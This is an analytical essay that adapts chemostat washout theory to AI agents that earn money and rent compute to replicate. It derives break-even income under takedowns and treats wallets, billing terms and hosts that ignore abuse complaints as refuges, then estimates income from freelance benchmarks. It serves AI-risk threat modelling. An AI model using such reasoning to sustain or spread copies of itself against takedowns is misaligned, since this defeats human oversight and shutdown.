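# Population thresholds and limits for AI agents that buy their own compute

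## The chemostat and the washout condition

A self-funding AI agent is a program that earns money, for instance by doing small paid jobs online, and spends part of it renting the computers it runs on. Some writers on AI risk ask what would happen if such an agent could also pay for another instance of itself, which could then pay for another. Here, a *copy* is a running instance that earns money, pays its own bills and can pay for one more instance. A copy disappears when its money runs out or when there is a *takedown*, meaning that somebody shuts it down, bans it or closes its account.

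A risk analyst needs to know whether a population of copies could persist without subsidy and, if so, how large it would be. Persistence and size can vary separately. A population may be in no danger of dying out and still number only a few dozen, because little paid work is available to it. A large one may be so close to the survival threshold that a modest rise in takedowns would end it.

Around 1950, microbiologists worked out both the population threshold and the limit for bacteria in a chemostat, a laboratory vessel into which fresh food flows at a steady rate while the contents overflow at the same rate. The bacteria disappear from the vessel unless they multiply fast enough to replace those lost in the overflow. If they persist, the food supply largely determines their number. Much of this reasoning applies to copies of an AI agent, with income in place of food and takedowns in place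 of overflow, but there are differences that change the estimated number of copies.

### Purchase and contagion

Epidemic models are the more familiar mathematics of spreading, but they are the wrong starting point for agents that buy their own compute, because a pathogen doesn't have to accumulate resources before it spreads and its growth is limited by the supply of uninfected hosts. In a textbook epidemic, new infections arise when an infected host meets an uninfected one. If each early case leads to three more, the outbreak grows until two thirds of the hosts are immune, when each case leads to only one more, and then it declines. A computer worm that breaks into unpatched machines follows much the same course, with vulnerable machines in place of hosts.

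A copy that buys its compute does not need a vulnerable machine, because a cloud provider will rent a machine to a customer who pays and passes its checks. To reproduce, the copy needs enough money for a first lease and any set-up costs. If these total $300, a copy that clears $10 a day above its bills can afford a new copy every 30 days, and one that clears $1 a day can afford one every 300 days. A copy that only covers its bills will never have a descendant, however many idle servers are available.

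Patching software deprives a worm of machines but doesn't stop an agent that pays for its compute, which a defender has to reach through its earnings, accounts or suppliers. An epidemic that leaves its survivors immune also uses up its hosts and subsides even if nobody intervenes, whereas buyers keep posting paid work, so a population of agents living on that work can continue indefinitely at whatever size the flow supports. (The contrast is weaker for endemic diseases, which live on a flow of newborn hosts, and an agent that stole its compute would behave more like a worm.) The chemostat models a population of this kind, a consumer living on a steady inflow.

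### The vessel

Novick and Szilard (1950), in *Experiments with the Chemostat on Spontaneous Mutations of Bacteria*, wanted to keep bacteria growing for a long time at a rate well below their normal one. They did this by restricting the supply of a single nutrient. Every strain needs several nutrients to grow, including phosphorus, sulphur and a source of carbon. If all but one are plentiful, the growth rate depends on the one in short supply, which they called the controlling growth factor and most later writers call the limiting nutrient.

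In Novick and Szilard's chemostat, nutrient liquid ran from a storage tank into a growth tube at a constant rate. Air bubbling through the tube kept the bacteria evenly spread, and an overflow kept the volume fixed, so liquid left as fast as it entered and carried bacteria with it. The *dilution rate*, D, which they called the "washing-out rate", is the flow divided by the volume. In one of their runs, the tube held 20 cubic centimetres and the bacteria's growth rate matched a flow of 10 cubic centimetres an hour, so D was 0.5 per hour. At that rate, a population that did not grow would fall to about 61 per cent of its size in an hour, and the average bacterium would spend two hours in the tube.

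Jacques Monod, a biologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, built a similar device and published its theory in the same year. According to a history of the mathematics from the University of Wollongong, Monod found that a population can survive only if the liquid stays in the vessel long enough, and Novick and Szilard worked out the steady state for general growth laws and named the device.

### Monod's growth curve

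The algebra needs a rule linking growth to food. Bacteria in a rich broth grow at some top speed that extra food cannot raise. Bacteria with no food do not grow. Between these ends the growth rate climbs steeply at first, almost in proportion to the concentration of the limiting nutrient, and then flattens out. Monod's formula for this curve is

μ(S) = μmax S / (K + S)

where S is the concentration of the nutrient in the vessel, μ(S) the growth rate at that concentration, μmax the top speed, and K the concentration at which growth runs at half its top speed. With μmax at 1 per hour and K at 0.2 grams per litre, bacteria grow at 0.5 per hour when S is 0.2, at 0.91 when S is 2, and at 0.98 when S is 10. A rate of 1 per hour means a doubling about every 42 minutes.

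The formula has the same shape as the equation for how fast an enzyme works on its raw material, which is suggestive because cells take up food using enzymes. But Monod's formula is a curve fitted to measurements, not derived from how a cell works, and K and μmax change with the strain, the temperature and the medium.

The *yield* Y is the mass of bacteria that grows from a gram of nutrient. Monod (1949), in *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures*, treated it as a constant and supported this with evidence. In one set of measurements that he reprinted, purple bacteria received 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 milligrams of acetate per millilitre and grew to 0.18, 0.36, 0.70 and 1.12 milligrams per millilitre. The yield stayed between 0.35 and 0.37 over this sixfold range. Monod pointed out that a constant yield implies that a cell takes the same amount of food to make whether food is rich or poor, and that growth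 stops only when the nutrient has completely run out. He added that neither statement could be strictly true. His caution about the second matters a good deal for copies of an AI agent, because they have to pay rent.

### From two balances to washout

The rest of the model consists of one balance equation for the nutrient and one for the bacteria. S0 is the concentration of nutrient in the incoming liquid, and N is the density of bacteria in the vessel.

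dS/dt = D(S0 − S) − μ(S)N/Y

dN/dt = (μ(S) − D)N

In the nutrient equation, liquid enters at concentration S0 and leaves at concentration S, which gives the term D(S0 − S). The bacteria produce μ(S)N of new growth per hour, and each gram of growth uses up 1/Y grams of nutrient. In the equation for the bacteria, growth adds μ(S) per head and the overflow removes D per head. Chisholm's lecture notes, *Introduction to Chemostat Theory*, use the same pair of equations with the nutrient content of a single cell in place of the yield.

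In a steady state, neither S nor N changes. The bacterial population N stays constant if and only if it is zero or μ(S) equals D.

Take N = 0. Nothing eats the nutrient, so S rises to S0. To see whether an empty vessel stays empty, drop a few bacteria in. They are too few to affect the nutrient, so they grow at μ(S0) and leave at D. If μ(S0) is greater than D their number rises. If it is smaller they dwindle to nothing, and the same fate awaits a large population, because the nutrient concentration cannot stay above S0 and growth can therefore never catch up with the outflow. This is *washout*: extinction because losses exceed births even when the resource is at its most plentiful. The population persists only if

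μ(S0) > D

or, with Monod's curve put in, D < μmax S0/(K + S0).

Suppose the condition holds. Then the bacteria multiply and eat, the nutrient falls, and growth slows until μ(S) has come down to D. Setting μmax S/(K + S) equal to D and solving for S gives the nutrient left over:

S* = K D / (μmax − D)

The steady-state nutrient concentration in the vessel does not depend on the supply concentration S0. Novick and Szilard explained that when the experimenter enriches the feed, the concentration in the vessel rises for a time, so the bacteria grow faster and become more numerous. The larger population takes up more nutrient, and the concentration falls until growth again only matches the outflow, which happens at the old concentration but with more bacteria in the vessel.

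How many there are comes from the nutrient account. At the steady state μ equals D, so D(S0 − S*) = D N*/Y, and

N* = Y(S0 − S*)

Unlike S*, N* increases linearly with S0. It is positive only if S0 exceeds S*, which is the persistence condition in another form. S* is therefore also the feed concentration above which the population can survive at that dilution rate.

The system settles at this steady state. The total nutrient, counting both what is free and what is built into bacteria, is S + N/Y. The growth terms cancel in its rate of change, so the total moves toward S0 at rate D whatever the bacteria do. After a few turnovers of the vessel, N is therefore Y(S0 − S), and each additional bacterium leaves less food for the others. A population above N* must then shrink, and one below it must grow. According to the University of Wollongong history, Koga and Humphrey confirmed in 1967 that the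 basic model has no sustained oscillations.

These results do not depend much on Monod's curve. Novick and Szilard's argument covers any growth rate that depends on the concentration of one nutrient, and S* is still independent of supply under a different formula. This independence does require growth per head to depend only on the nutrient, and losses per head to stay the same however many bacteria there are. It fails if waste products slow growth as the vessel fills up, or if growth lags behind a change in the nutrient. Critics of the theory pointed out in the 1950s that either effect can make the population oscillate. Cells that store nutrient also fit the assumptions poorly.

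### A worked example

Suppose the maximum growth rate μmax is 1 per hour, the half-saturation constant K is 0.2 grams per litre, the nutrient concentration in the inflow S0 is 10 grams per litre, and the yield Y is 0.5. Washout occurs at a dilution rate D of 10/10.2, or 0.98 per hour. At D = 0.5 per hour, the leftover nutrient is 0.2 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.2 grams per litre, and the population is 0.5 × (10 − 0.2) = 4.9 grams per litre.

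| Dilution rate D (per hour) | Leftover nutrient S* (g/L) | Bacteria N* (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 4.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.97 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 |

Raising the dilution rate D from 0.1 to 0.8 makes the outflow eight times as fast and reduces the population by about 8 per cent. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 speeds up the outflow by only 3 per cent but reduces the population by 97 per cent. Someone who raised D in steps and watched only the population density would see almost no change for a long time, and might conclude, shortly before the bacteria disappeared, that the outflow had no effect.

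When food is abundant, the supply concentration S0 determines the size of the population, while the maximum growth rate determines whether it survives. Doubling S0 to 20 grams per litre raises the population at D = 0.5 from 4.9 to 9.9 but moves the washout point only from 0.98 to 0.99, because the original supply was already rich enough to let the bacteria grow at nearly their maximum rate. When food is scarce, the supply affects survival too. Cutting S0 to 0.4 lowers the washout point to 0.67, and at 0.2, the value of S* for D = 0.5, a population at that dilution rate washes out.

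Small populations also grow more slowly near the washout threshold. A few bacteria placed in a fresh vessel double every 1.4 hours at D = 0.5, but every 67 hours at D = 0.97. Populations just inside the threshold therefore recover very slowly from a setback, and over a short period they are hard to distinguish from populations that are dying out.

Because S* depends on D and not on S0, someone who measures only the nutrient left in the vessel can work out how fast the bacteria are being lost but not how many there are. By analogy, someone who saw only a shortage of unclaimed small jobs on a website could not tell whether a hundred copies or a hundred thousand were living on such jobs.

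### How the theory fared in the laboratory

Novick and Szilard first measured how the growth rate of their bacteria depended on the concentration of a limiting nutrient. They used the amino acid tryptophan, which their strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* could not make. They put about 100 bacteria per cubic centimetre into flasks with different amounts of tryptophan, kept the flasks at 37°C, and counted colonies over time. At low concentrations the growth rate rose in proportion to the tryptophan, but above about 10 micrograms per litre it no longer rose noticeably. The growth rate peaked at about 0.86 per hour and reached half that value at about 1 microgram per litre, or about three molecules of tryptophan in a volume the size of one bacterium.

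They also found that a bacterium used up 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams of tryptophan. From that they calculated a density of 50 million bacteria per cubic centimetre on a feed of 100 micrograms per litre, and 500 million on a feed of 1,000. If the bacteria spend two hours in the tube on average, Monod's formula with their K and μmax gives roughly 1.4 micrograms per litre of leftover tryptophan for both feeds, about a seven-hundredth of the richer one. These densities are predictions from flask measurements. The paper's experiments were designed to study mutation, not to test the balance equations against a range of flows. In the long runs, a faster-growing mutant had replaced the original strain after ten days. The equations leave out this kind of competition, which needs its own theory.

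Herbert, Elsworth and Telling studied the theory both mathematically and experimentally in 1956. According to the University of Wollongong account, they plotted the stable levels of nutrient and bacteria against the flow for several feed concentrations, gave an explicit formula for the washout point, and found the flow that produces the most new bacteria per hour. In the example above that flow is about 0.86 per hour, so an operator who wants the largest harvest has to run close to washout, which occurs at 0.98. According to the same account, the theory fit the measurements well at fast and medium flows and failed mainly at slow ones.

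The theory is somewhat less accurate near washout. In a thesis on continuous culture, Lipe found a maximum growth rate of 0.69 per hour both in closed flasks and under continuous flow, but the bacteria washed out more slowly than the equations predicted. The relation between nutrient and growth in those experiments also flattened out toward a maximum, as Monod's curve does, but did not follow the published formulas. This is limited evidence from one thesis, and it does not establish the cause. Two possible causes are well known. The equations assume perfect mixing, which real vessels only approach. Bacteria also stick to the walls, where the overflow cannot carry them off, and their offspring keep dropping back into the liquid.

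Even a small refuge of this sort can prevent extinction. In the worked example at D = 1.1, well beyond washout, the free-floating bacteria lose about 12 per cent of their number per hour, net. If the wall releases 0.01 grams of bacteria per litre each hour, the population settles where the loss balances the release, at about 0.08 grams per litre, and stays there as long as the wall growth does. The threshold then separates a large population from a small remnant, which can grow back if the flow slows. Copies on a host that ignores abuse complaints would be like the bacteria on the wall. An average takedown rate across all hosts would then overstate the chance of extinction.

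### Losses and upkeep that the simple model leaves out

The basic model predicts that the density of bacteria keeps rising toward its maximum as the flow slows. In experiments published by Herbert in 1958 and by Wase and Hough in 1966, density instead peaked at a moderate flow and fell toward zero as the flow slowed further. Herbert proposed that bacteria constantly consume part of their own mass to stay alive. Adding a loss at rate k per cell to the model removed the discrepancy. The same term can also represent death or predation, and counting the surviving cells is not enough to identify the cause.

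With total losses m = D + k, the steady state becomes μ(S*) = m, and

N* = Y D (S0 − S*) / m

The persistence condition still has the form μ(S0) > m, and the leftover nutrient still does not depend on the supply. Only the population formula changes, by a factor of D/m. In the worked example, a death rate of 0.05 per hour lowers the density from 4.9 to 4.4 grams per litre at D = 0.5. At D = 0.01 it lowers the density from nearly 5 to 0.8, because most of the bacteria now die in the vessel before the overflow carries them out.

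This correction matters more for copies than for bacteria. Speeding up a chemostat's pump removes bacteria faster but also delivers food faster, which is why the densities in the table hardly changed until washout was close. A takedown removes a copy without delivering extra work, so the loss rate m can rise while D stays the same. If food in the worked example keeps turning over at D = 0.5 and only the losses of bacteria rise, the density is 2.9 grams per litre at m = 0.8, compared with 4.6 in the table, and 2.3 at m = 0.9, compared with 4.1. Extinction still occurs at m = 0.98, but well before that point, removal shrinks the population roughly in inverse proportion to the loss rate.

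The amount of bacteria removed per hour, m times N*, barely changes, however. It is 2.45 grams per litre at m = 0.5 and 2.3 at m = 0.8, although the population is two fifths smaller. If copies behaved likewise, a steady monthly count of takedowns could come from a large population with a low removal rate per copy or a much smaller one with a high rate.

The remaining correction to the basic model accounts for upkeep, the energy a living cell spends on repairing itself and keeping its chemistry in order. Only the surplus is available for growth. Biologists had held this view since the late 1920s, but their instruments were too coarse to support it until McGrew and Mallette's study in 1962. Pirt added the idea to the chemostat equations in 1965 as a fixed amount of nutrient that each cell uses for upkeep. At slow flows, density falls in proportion to D in both his version and the one with a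 death rate. Marr and colleagues had fitted data from continuous cultures in 1963 with a formula consistent with either version, but they did not write out their equations. According to the University of Wollongong history, nobody can now be certain which one they had in mind.

The two corrections are easy to distinguish for copies, because rent is a recurring expense and a takedown is a single event. A copy owes rent on its computer every day, whether or not it has found work, and must pay it before saving toward a birth. In Monod's model, bacteria keep growing, if slowly, on even a trace of food. A copy can no longer save toward a birth once its income only just covers its rent, which happens well before that income reaches zero. If takedowns also remove copies, the population needs a higher income per copy just to hold steady.

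## The break-even condition for a copy that pays for its own compute

How much higher that income has to be depends on how often copies disappear and on what it costs to replace one.

### From leases to a growth rate

In the simplest model of births, copies spend all their income on compute leases. A lease costs L dollars and keeps one copy running for T days, so a copy that earns w dollars a day buys w/L leases a day. If the leases expire at evenly spread times, a fraction 1/T of them lapses each day. The number of copies then grows, per copy and per day, at the rate

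g = w/L − 1/T

The rent per day is c = L/T, so g also equals (w − c)/L. Therefore, g is the same whether copies keep buying new leases as old ones lapse or each copy renews its own lease and spends only the surplus on new copies.

The two accounts diverge once a new copy costs more than a renewal, which it does if the parent has to open accounts and install software for it. Let P, the *price of a new copy*, be its first lease plus this set-up cost. A copy that renews its own lease pays for set-up only when it has a descendant. Takedowns remove a further share h of the copies each day, so

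g = (w − c)/P − h

where the *running cost* c can include tools and fees as well as rent. The *break-even income* w* is the income at which g is zero:

w* = c + hP

The term hP is the expected cost of replacement. If 1 per cent of copies disappear each day and each costs $800 to replace, every copy has to earn $8 a day on top of its own bills to keep the population constant.

The formula for g holds when w is at least c. If income is lower, a *lineage* (a copy and all its descendants) cannot renew all its leases, so it loses copies to lapsed leases as well as to takedowns.

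### A copy that earns $28 a day

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, advertises that its M2.5 model costs $1 an hour to run continuously at 100 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word). This section uses that price, $24 a day, as the running cost c. It is MiniMax's own figure and covers only the model. At 50 tokens per second, MiniMax quotes $0.30 an hour, or $7.20 a day, so c depends heavily on how fast a copy has to work.

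Suppose also that a copy buys compute 30 days at a time for $720, that set-up costs $80, and that takedowns remove 1 per cent of copies a day. These round numbers are illustrative, not measured. A new copy then costs $800, and w* = 24 + 0.01 × 800 = $32.

A copy that earns $28 a day has $4 left after paying its bills. It needs 200 days to save the $800 that a successor costs, but the average copy lasts only 100 days before a takedown. Each copy therefore pays for half a successor on average, and the population dies out. The table shows the same calculation for other incomes.

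| Income per copy (w) | Surplus per day | Successors per copy | Growth per day (g) | 1,000 copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $0 | 0 | −1% | 26 |
| $28 | $4 | 0.5 | −0.5% | 160 |
| $32 | $8 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| $36 | $12 | 1.5 | +0.5% | 6,200 |
| $40 | $16 | 2 | +1% | 38,500 |

The last two rows assume that income per copy stays the same as copies multiply. This would not last long once the copies competed for the same jobs.

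An auditor of a single copy at $28 would find a 14 per cent profit margin but no sign that the population was halving every 139 days, because the copy is never billed for its replacement. Estimating h requires other data, such as how long accounts of this kind usually last.

### How closely the terms match

The formula for w* has an exact counterpart in microbiology. Kundu, Marozava and colleagues (2019), in *Defining lower limits of biodegradation*, grew a soil bacterium on atrazine, a weedkiller, and described its growth with a version of the upkeep equation that Pirt introduced:

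μ = Y(q − m)

A gram of cells takes up an amount of food q per hour and needs an amount m for upkeep, and each gram of food left over produces an amount of growth Y. Setting growth equal to the outflow rate D gives q = m + D/Y. The equivalent condition for copies is w = c + hP, where income w replaces uptake, running cost c replaces upkeep, the takedown rate h replaces outflow, and 1/P copies per dollar replaces the yield.

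Not every part of the chemostat carries over so well.

| In the chemostat | For copies | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrient in the vessel, S | *Open work*, R: paid tasks on offer that nobody has taken | Loose: tasks differ in price and difficulty |
| Nutrient in the feed, S0 | Open work if there were no copies | Loose: buyers may post more tasks when work becomes cheap |
| Uptake per cell, q | Tasks done, which bring in w dollars a day | Loose: a buyer can refuse a finished task |
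| Upkeep, m | Running cost, c | Exact in the equation, but cells can reduce their upkeep |
| Yield, Y | 1/P copies per dollar of surplus | Exact if no savings disappear in takedowns |
| Growth, μ | Copies bought, (w − c)/P | Exact as an average, though copies come one at a time |
| Outflow of cells, D | Lapsed leases, 1/T | Loose: a copy can prevent a lapse by paying |
| Death rate, k | Takedowns, h | Exact if h does not depend on the number of copies |
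| Outflow of nutrient, D | Tasks that expire or go to human workers | Loose: this happens at a rate of its own |

The two outflow rows are the most troublesome. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (Rapaport and Veruete, 2017) relies on nutrient and cells leaving together, which fixes their total in the long run. *A modified chemostat exhibiting competitive exclusion "reversal"* (2023) uses the removal rate D + k, which suits copies better. But no conservation law links the number of copies to the number of open tasks, because most of the money that copies earn goes to cloud providers. This does not affect the threshold w*, but estimating population size requires separate figures for the supply of work.

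The analogy between a cell's upkeep and a copy's is looser than the equation suggests. Kundu and colleagues also used a retentostat, a chemostat with a filter that keeps the cells in the vessel while the liquid flows out. Over 42 days growth almost stopped, with the doubling time reaching 265 days, and the cells' upkeep fell to about half its level in the ordinary chemostat. A copy that has signed a lease cannot cut its upkeep this way, but a copy that pays by the token can work less when jobs are scarce. For that copy, treating c as fixed would overstate w*.

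The retentostat also corresponds to a world without takedowns. No cells leave it, so the bacteria need only enough food for upkeep, just as w* falls to c when h is zero. Near break-even, upkeep takes most of a copy's budget, $24 of every $32 in the example. *Pichia pastoris Exhibits High Viability and a Low Maintenance Energy Requirement*, a paper on yeast, notes that slowly growing microbes also spend a large fraction of their energy supply on maintenance.

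The break-even income w* may also be out of reach however much work is available. Rapaport and Veruete set the break-even nutrient level S* to infinity for a species that cannot outgrow the outflow on any amount of food. Similarly, if w* is $32 a day and a copy can earn at most $30 a day at full capacity, more open work would not keep its lineage from dying out.

### Revenue and spawning as separate conditions

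*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence that an AI agent might reach. At level 1, the agent uses tools, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and compute and can stop it by ending the process. At level 2, the agent controls its own money and expects to earn at least its operating cost, which includes running the model, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still depends on a particular host, which can shut it down regardless of its balance. At level 3, the agent can start new instances elsewhere, so its lineage outlives any one instance. At level 4, it can also revise its strategies, tools and code as conditions change.

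Levels 2 and 3 each come with an inequality. The revenue condition for level 2 is

expected revenue ≥ operating cost

and the spawning condition for level 3 is

λspawn > λtakedown

where the two rates are those at which new instances come online and existing ones disappear. Qu and colleagues connect the conditions in words, since they say that an agent can reproduce once its capital exceeds a "replication budget", but that budget does not appear in either inequality.

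If copies pay for their successors out of earnings, the formula for g gives a spawn rate per copy of (w − c)/P. The spawning condition requires this rate to exceed the takedown rate h, so (w − c)/P > h, or w > c + hP. Any copy that meets this condition also meets the revenue condition, because hP cannot be negative.

The revenue condition alone does not account for lost copies. The copy that earns $28 a day meets it, and so does one that earns $100 a day where takedowns remove 10 per cent of copies daily. Break-even income in that case is $104 a day, so the population shrinks even though each copy earns four times its running cost.

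The spawning condition on its own can mislead in the opposite direction, because a lineage may be spending money it did not earn. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, wrote software that rents a server, distributes freely licensed videos from it, and rents further servers when it has enough money. In one run in a simulated server market, they gave the first server €10,000 and no income. The software started 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the first one did not expire until day 49. Judged by births and losses in the first month, the lineage met the spawning condition by a wide margin. But the €10,000 paid for 3,061 server-days of rent and nothing replaced it, so every server had expired by day 153.

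Dogariu and Pouwelse put a server's break-even income at €3.27 a day, which covers only the rent. That is correct if servers are never taken down. If 1 per cent of servers are taken down each day and a 30-day lease costs €98, a server would need to earn €4.25 a day, even if set-up cost nothing.

### What counts as one copy

Income, cost and losses must all refer to the same unit. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a unit as an active system that can help add more units, not a machine, process or model call. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. Moving or restarting a system does not add to the population.

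Suppose that one copy consists of a controller and three subagents, and that together they earn $40 a day and cost $24 a day to run. Their income is above the break-even level of $32. An estimator who counted each process as a copy and divided the income by four, but not the costs, would get $10 per copy and predict extinction. An estimator who compared the whole $40 with the $6 cost of one process would predict explosive growth. Processes can be counted consistently if P and the takedown rate also describe processes, but a single subagent generally cannot earn money or start a lineage by itself.

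A new instance that runs but cannot earn should not count as a birth. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes populations of programs that train small models and copy themselves, with a fixed compute budget in place of income. The paper counts only viable offspring, and an earlier experiment by the same researchers illustrates why. That experiment selected parents in proportion to how little compute each program used to replicate. A mutant that had destroyed its own genes barely trained its model, so it used very little compute and took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. For copies that live on paid work, the equivalent mistake would be to set P at the price of a server when a new copy also needs a working account and a way to find customers.

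Crawley and Tanaka's population equation does not include prices. In each interval, a unit tries to add others and succeeds with probability q, each success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of units disappears. The population grows if q exceeds μ/κ. (These symbols are separate from the ones used for bacteria.) In the example, losses over 30 days are about 0.3 per copy, so a copy that adds one unit per success needs a 30 per cent chance of success each month. A copy that earns $32 a day saves $240 in that time, which is 30 per cent of the price of a new copy, so the two calculations agree. However, their μ can include units that ran out of money, whereas c already includes the cost of renewals. Estimating h from a count of all vanished agents would therefore count lapsed leases twice.

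### Rented and owned machines

The $32 figure includes the cost of a full lease plus set-up for every takedown. This is right if copies continually top up their leases to stay 30 days ahead, as Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers roughly do. If a copy instead renews only when its lease expires, a takedown forfeits about half a lease on average, and w* falls to about $28.60. If it pays by the hour, it loses little more than the set-up cost, and w* is about $24.80.

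The population of the copy that earns $28 shrinks if it pays a month in advance, but could double about every 18 days under hourly billing. A host that demanded a year's rent in advance would raise w* to about $112. An estimator therefore needs the billing terms, which a model's advertised price does not include, as well as the daily price.

With an owned machine, c is small and P is large. Suppose that a computer costs $3,000, lasts 1,000 days and uses $2 of electricity and network access a day. If a takedown removes the machine, and the lineage loses 1 per cent of its machines a day to seizure and 0.1 per cent to wear, then w* = 2 + 0.011 × 3,000 = $35. If a takedown only closes an account that costs $80 to replace, the lineage keeps the machine and w* is about $5.80. The same takedown rate therefore gives very different thresholds, depending on what the defender removes.

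### Who holds the money, and where it goes

The formula for g assumes that savings remain after the copy that earned them is gone, as they do if many copies in a lineage pool their earnings. Qu and colleagues describe such a shared wallet and two alternatives. In one, each copy keeps its own wallet. In the other, each copy also pays part of its surplus into a second wallet that it shares with its developer. The researchers point out that a single shared wallet would let the developer stop the whole lineage from operating or reproducing by withdrawing the money.

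Separate wallets raise the threshold, because a takedown can destroy half-finished savings. Let x be the surplus per day, w − c. A copy needs P/x days to save for a descendant, and the chance that it survives that long is e^(−hP/x). The chance that it survives long enough for two is the square of this, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of descendants:

1 / (e^(hP/x) − 1)

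This equals one when x = hP/ln 2. In the example, that is $11.54 a day instead of $8, so w* rises from $32 to about $35.50. At $28 a day, a copy with its own wallet leaves about 0.16 descendants on average, compared with 0.5 when the lineage pools its money.

Dogariu and Pouwelse's design falls between the two arrangements. Each server has its own wallet, but one with less than two days of rent left sends its remaining funds to the richest server it can see. This saves the money if the software can predict when the rent will run out, but it would not help in a sudden shutdown, because the parent keeps no copy of the child's wallet key.

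Their servers also keep a reserve. By default, a server starts another only if it would still have 90 days of rent afterwards, and it then passes on 40 per cent of its remaining Bitcoin. Suppose the copies in the example followed the 90-day rule, which means holding $1,440 beyond the lease they have already paid for, and new copies started without a reserve. With separate wallets that disappear in a takedown, w* would be about $44. If the reserve belonged to the lineage and survived takedowns, w* would remain $32, but growth above that level would be slower. At an income of $40, the population would double every 194 days instead of 69, because each additional copy would need a $1,440 reserve as well as costing $800.

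Money that goes to a human also has a counterpart in microbiology. *Protein production dynamics and physiological adaptation of recombinant Komagataella phaffii*, a study of a yeast that makes a useful protein, adds a third term to Pirt's equation, so that the food supply is divided among growth, upkeep and product. If a human takes a share θ of each copy's surplus and the lineage pools the rest,

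w* = c + hP/(1 − θ)

An owner who takes half the surplus raises the break-even income from $32 to $40. Taking a fifth of gross income has the same effect, since four fifths of $40 is $32. Subsidies lower the threshold. A developer who pays for set-up or for replacing banned accounts can keep a lineage going below w*, and someone who saw only its steady population could mistake it for a self-supporting one.

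## Measuring income and cost: do present agents clear the threshold?

Checking whether a real agent earns more than the break-even income, w* = c + hP, requires estimates of its income and of c, h and P. Income is the hardest to estimate because very few agents have had to cover their costs from their earnings. The best substitute for earnings data is a test of whether a client would have paid for an agent's work.

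### Freelance projects with human judges

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built such a test out of jobs that freelancers had already done for money. They recruited 358 people on Upwork, a marketplace for remote work, and bought samples of their past projects for $41 each on average. After filtering, and with some projects from other sources, they had 240. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the work that the professional delivered. The jobs include sound production, logos, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. The professionals needed 28.9 hours on average and charged $632.60, but the medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200. (The total value is $143,991, which over 240 projects comes to $600 each, and the calculations below use that round figure.)

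An agent gets the brief and the files and must hand in finished work. Three trained evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails. Mazeika and colleagues expected it to drop as the agents' work became more complex.

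In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 8.3 per cent and its Claude Fable 5 on 15.8 per cent, though The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3 per cent. Apart from The Decoder's figure, these percentages are consistent with 6, 20, 38 and 99 passes out of 240 projects.

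Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the November figure among the results for the company's own model. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, reproduces a leaderboard of 10 November with the same score at the top. Both also give the same scores for Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3 per cent), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8) and Claude Fable 5.1 (17.9). They probably draw on one set of evaluations, which would make the November figure a single measurement reported twice. According to the Dutch article, the Center for AI Safety announced the jump and said that the score was doubling every three months. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent averages out at about that pace, but it was uneven. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored only two points more than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 then more than doubled the score.

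*Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard from Scale Labs, which helped to build the index, gives no confidence intervals. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be roughly 35 to 48 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 11 to 20 per cent for Fable 5. The projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so the uncertainty about freelance work in general is larger.

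Another test of real work gave less favourable results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at their own research institute, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65 per cent against the institute's criteria. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the institute's standard for an employee. Partial scores are of little use for estimating income, because a client who rejects a job two thirds done may pay nothing for it. Epoch AI's page on the *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark made by others, carries the label "Not enough info".

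### The same score at different prices

The automation rate counts projects, but whether a copy can support itself depends on the money it earns. Its *net pay per attempt*, v, is the price of a job times the chance that the buyer accepts the result. If an attempt costs $150, which was the spending limit for Fable 5 in July, v must be at least $150 to cover it. That requires a success rate of 75 per cent at the median price of $200, or 25 per cent at the mean of $600. Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3 per cent lies between the two.

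The answers differ so much because a minority of expensive projects account for most of the money. Half of the projects are priced at $200 or less, so the cheaper 120 are worth at most $24,000 together, a sixth of the total. An agent that completed only those would score 50 per cent but bring in at most $100 per attempt, a loss if each attempt costs $150. An agent that completed only the 60 most expensive would score 25 per cent but bring in at least $250 per attempt. For Fable 5.2, v would be at most $83 if its 99 successes were the cheapest projects and at least $412 if they were the most expensive.

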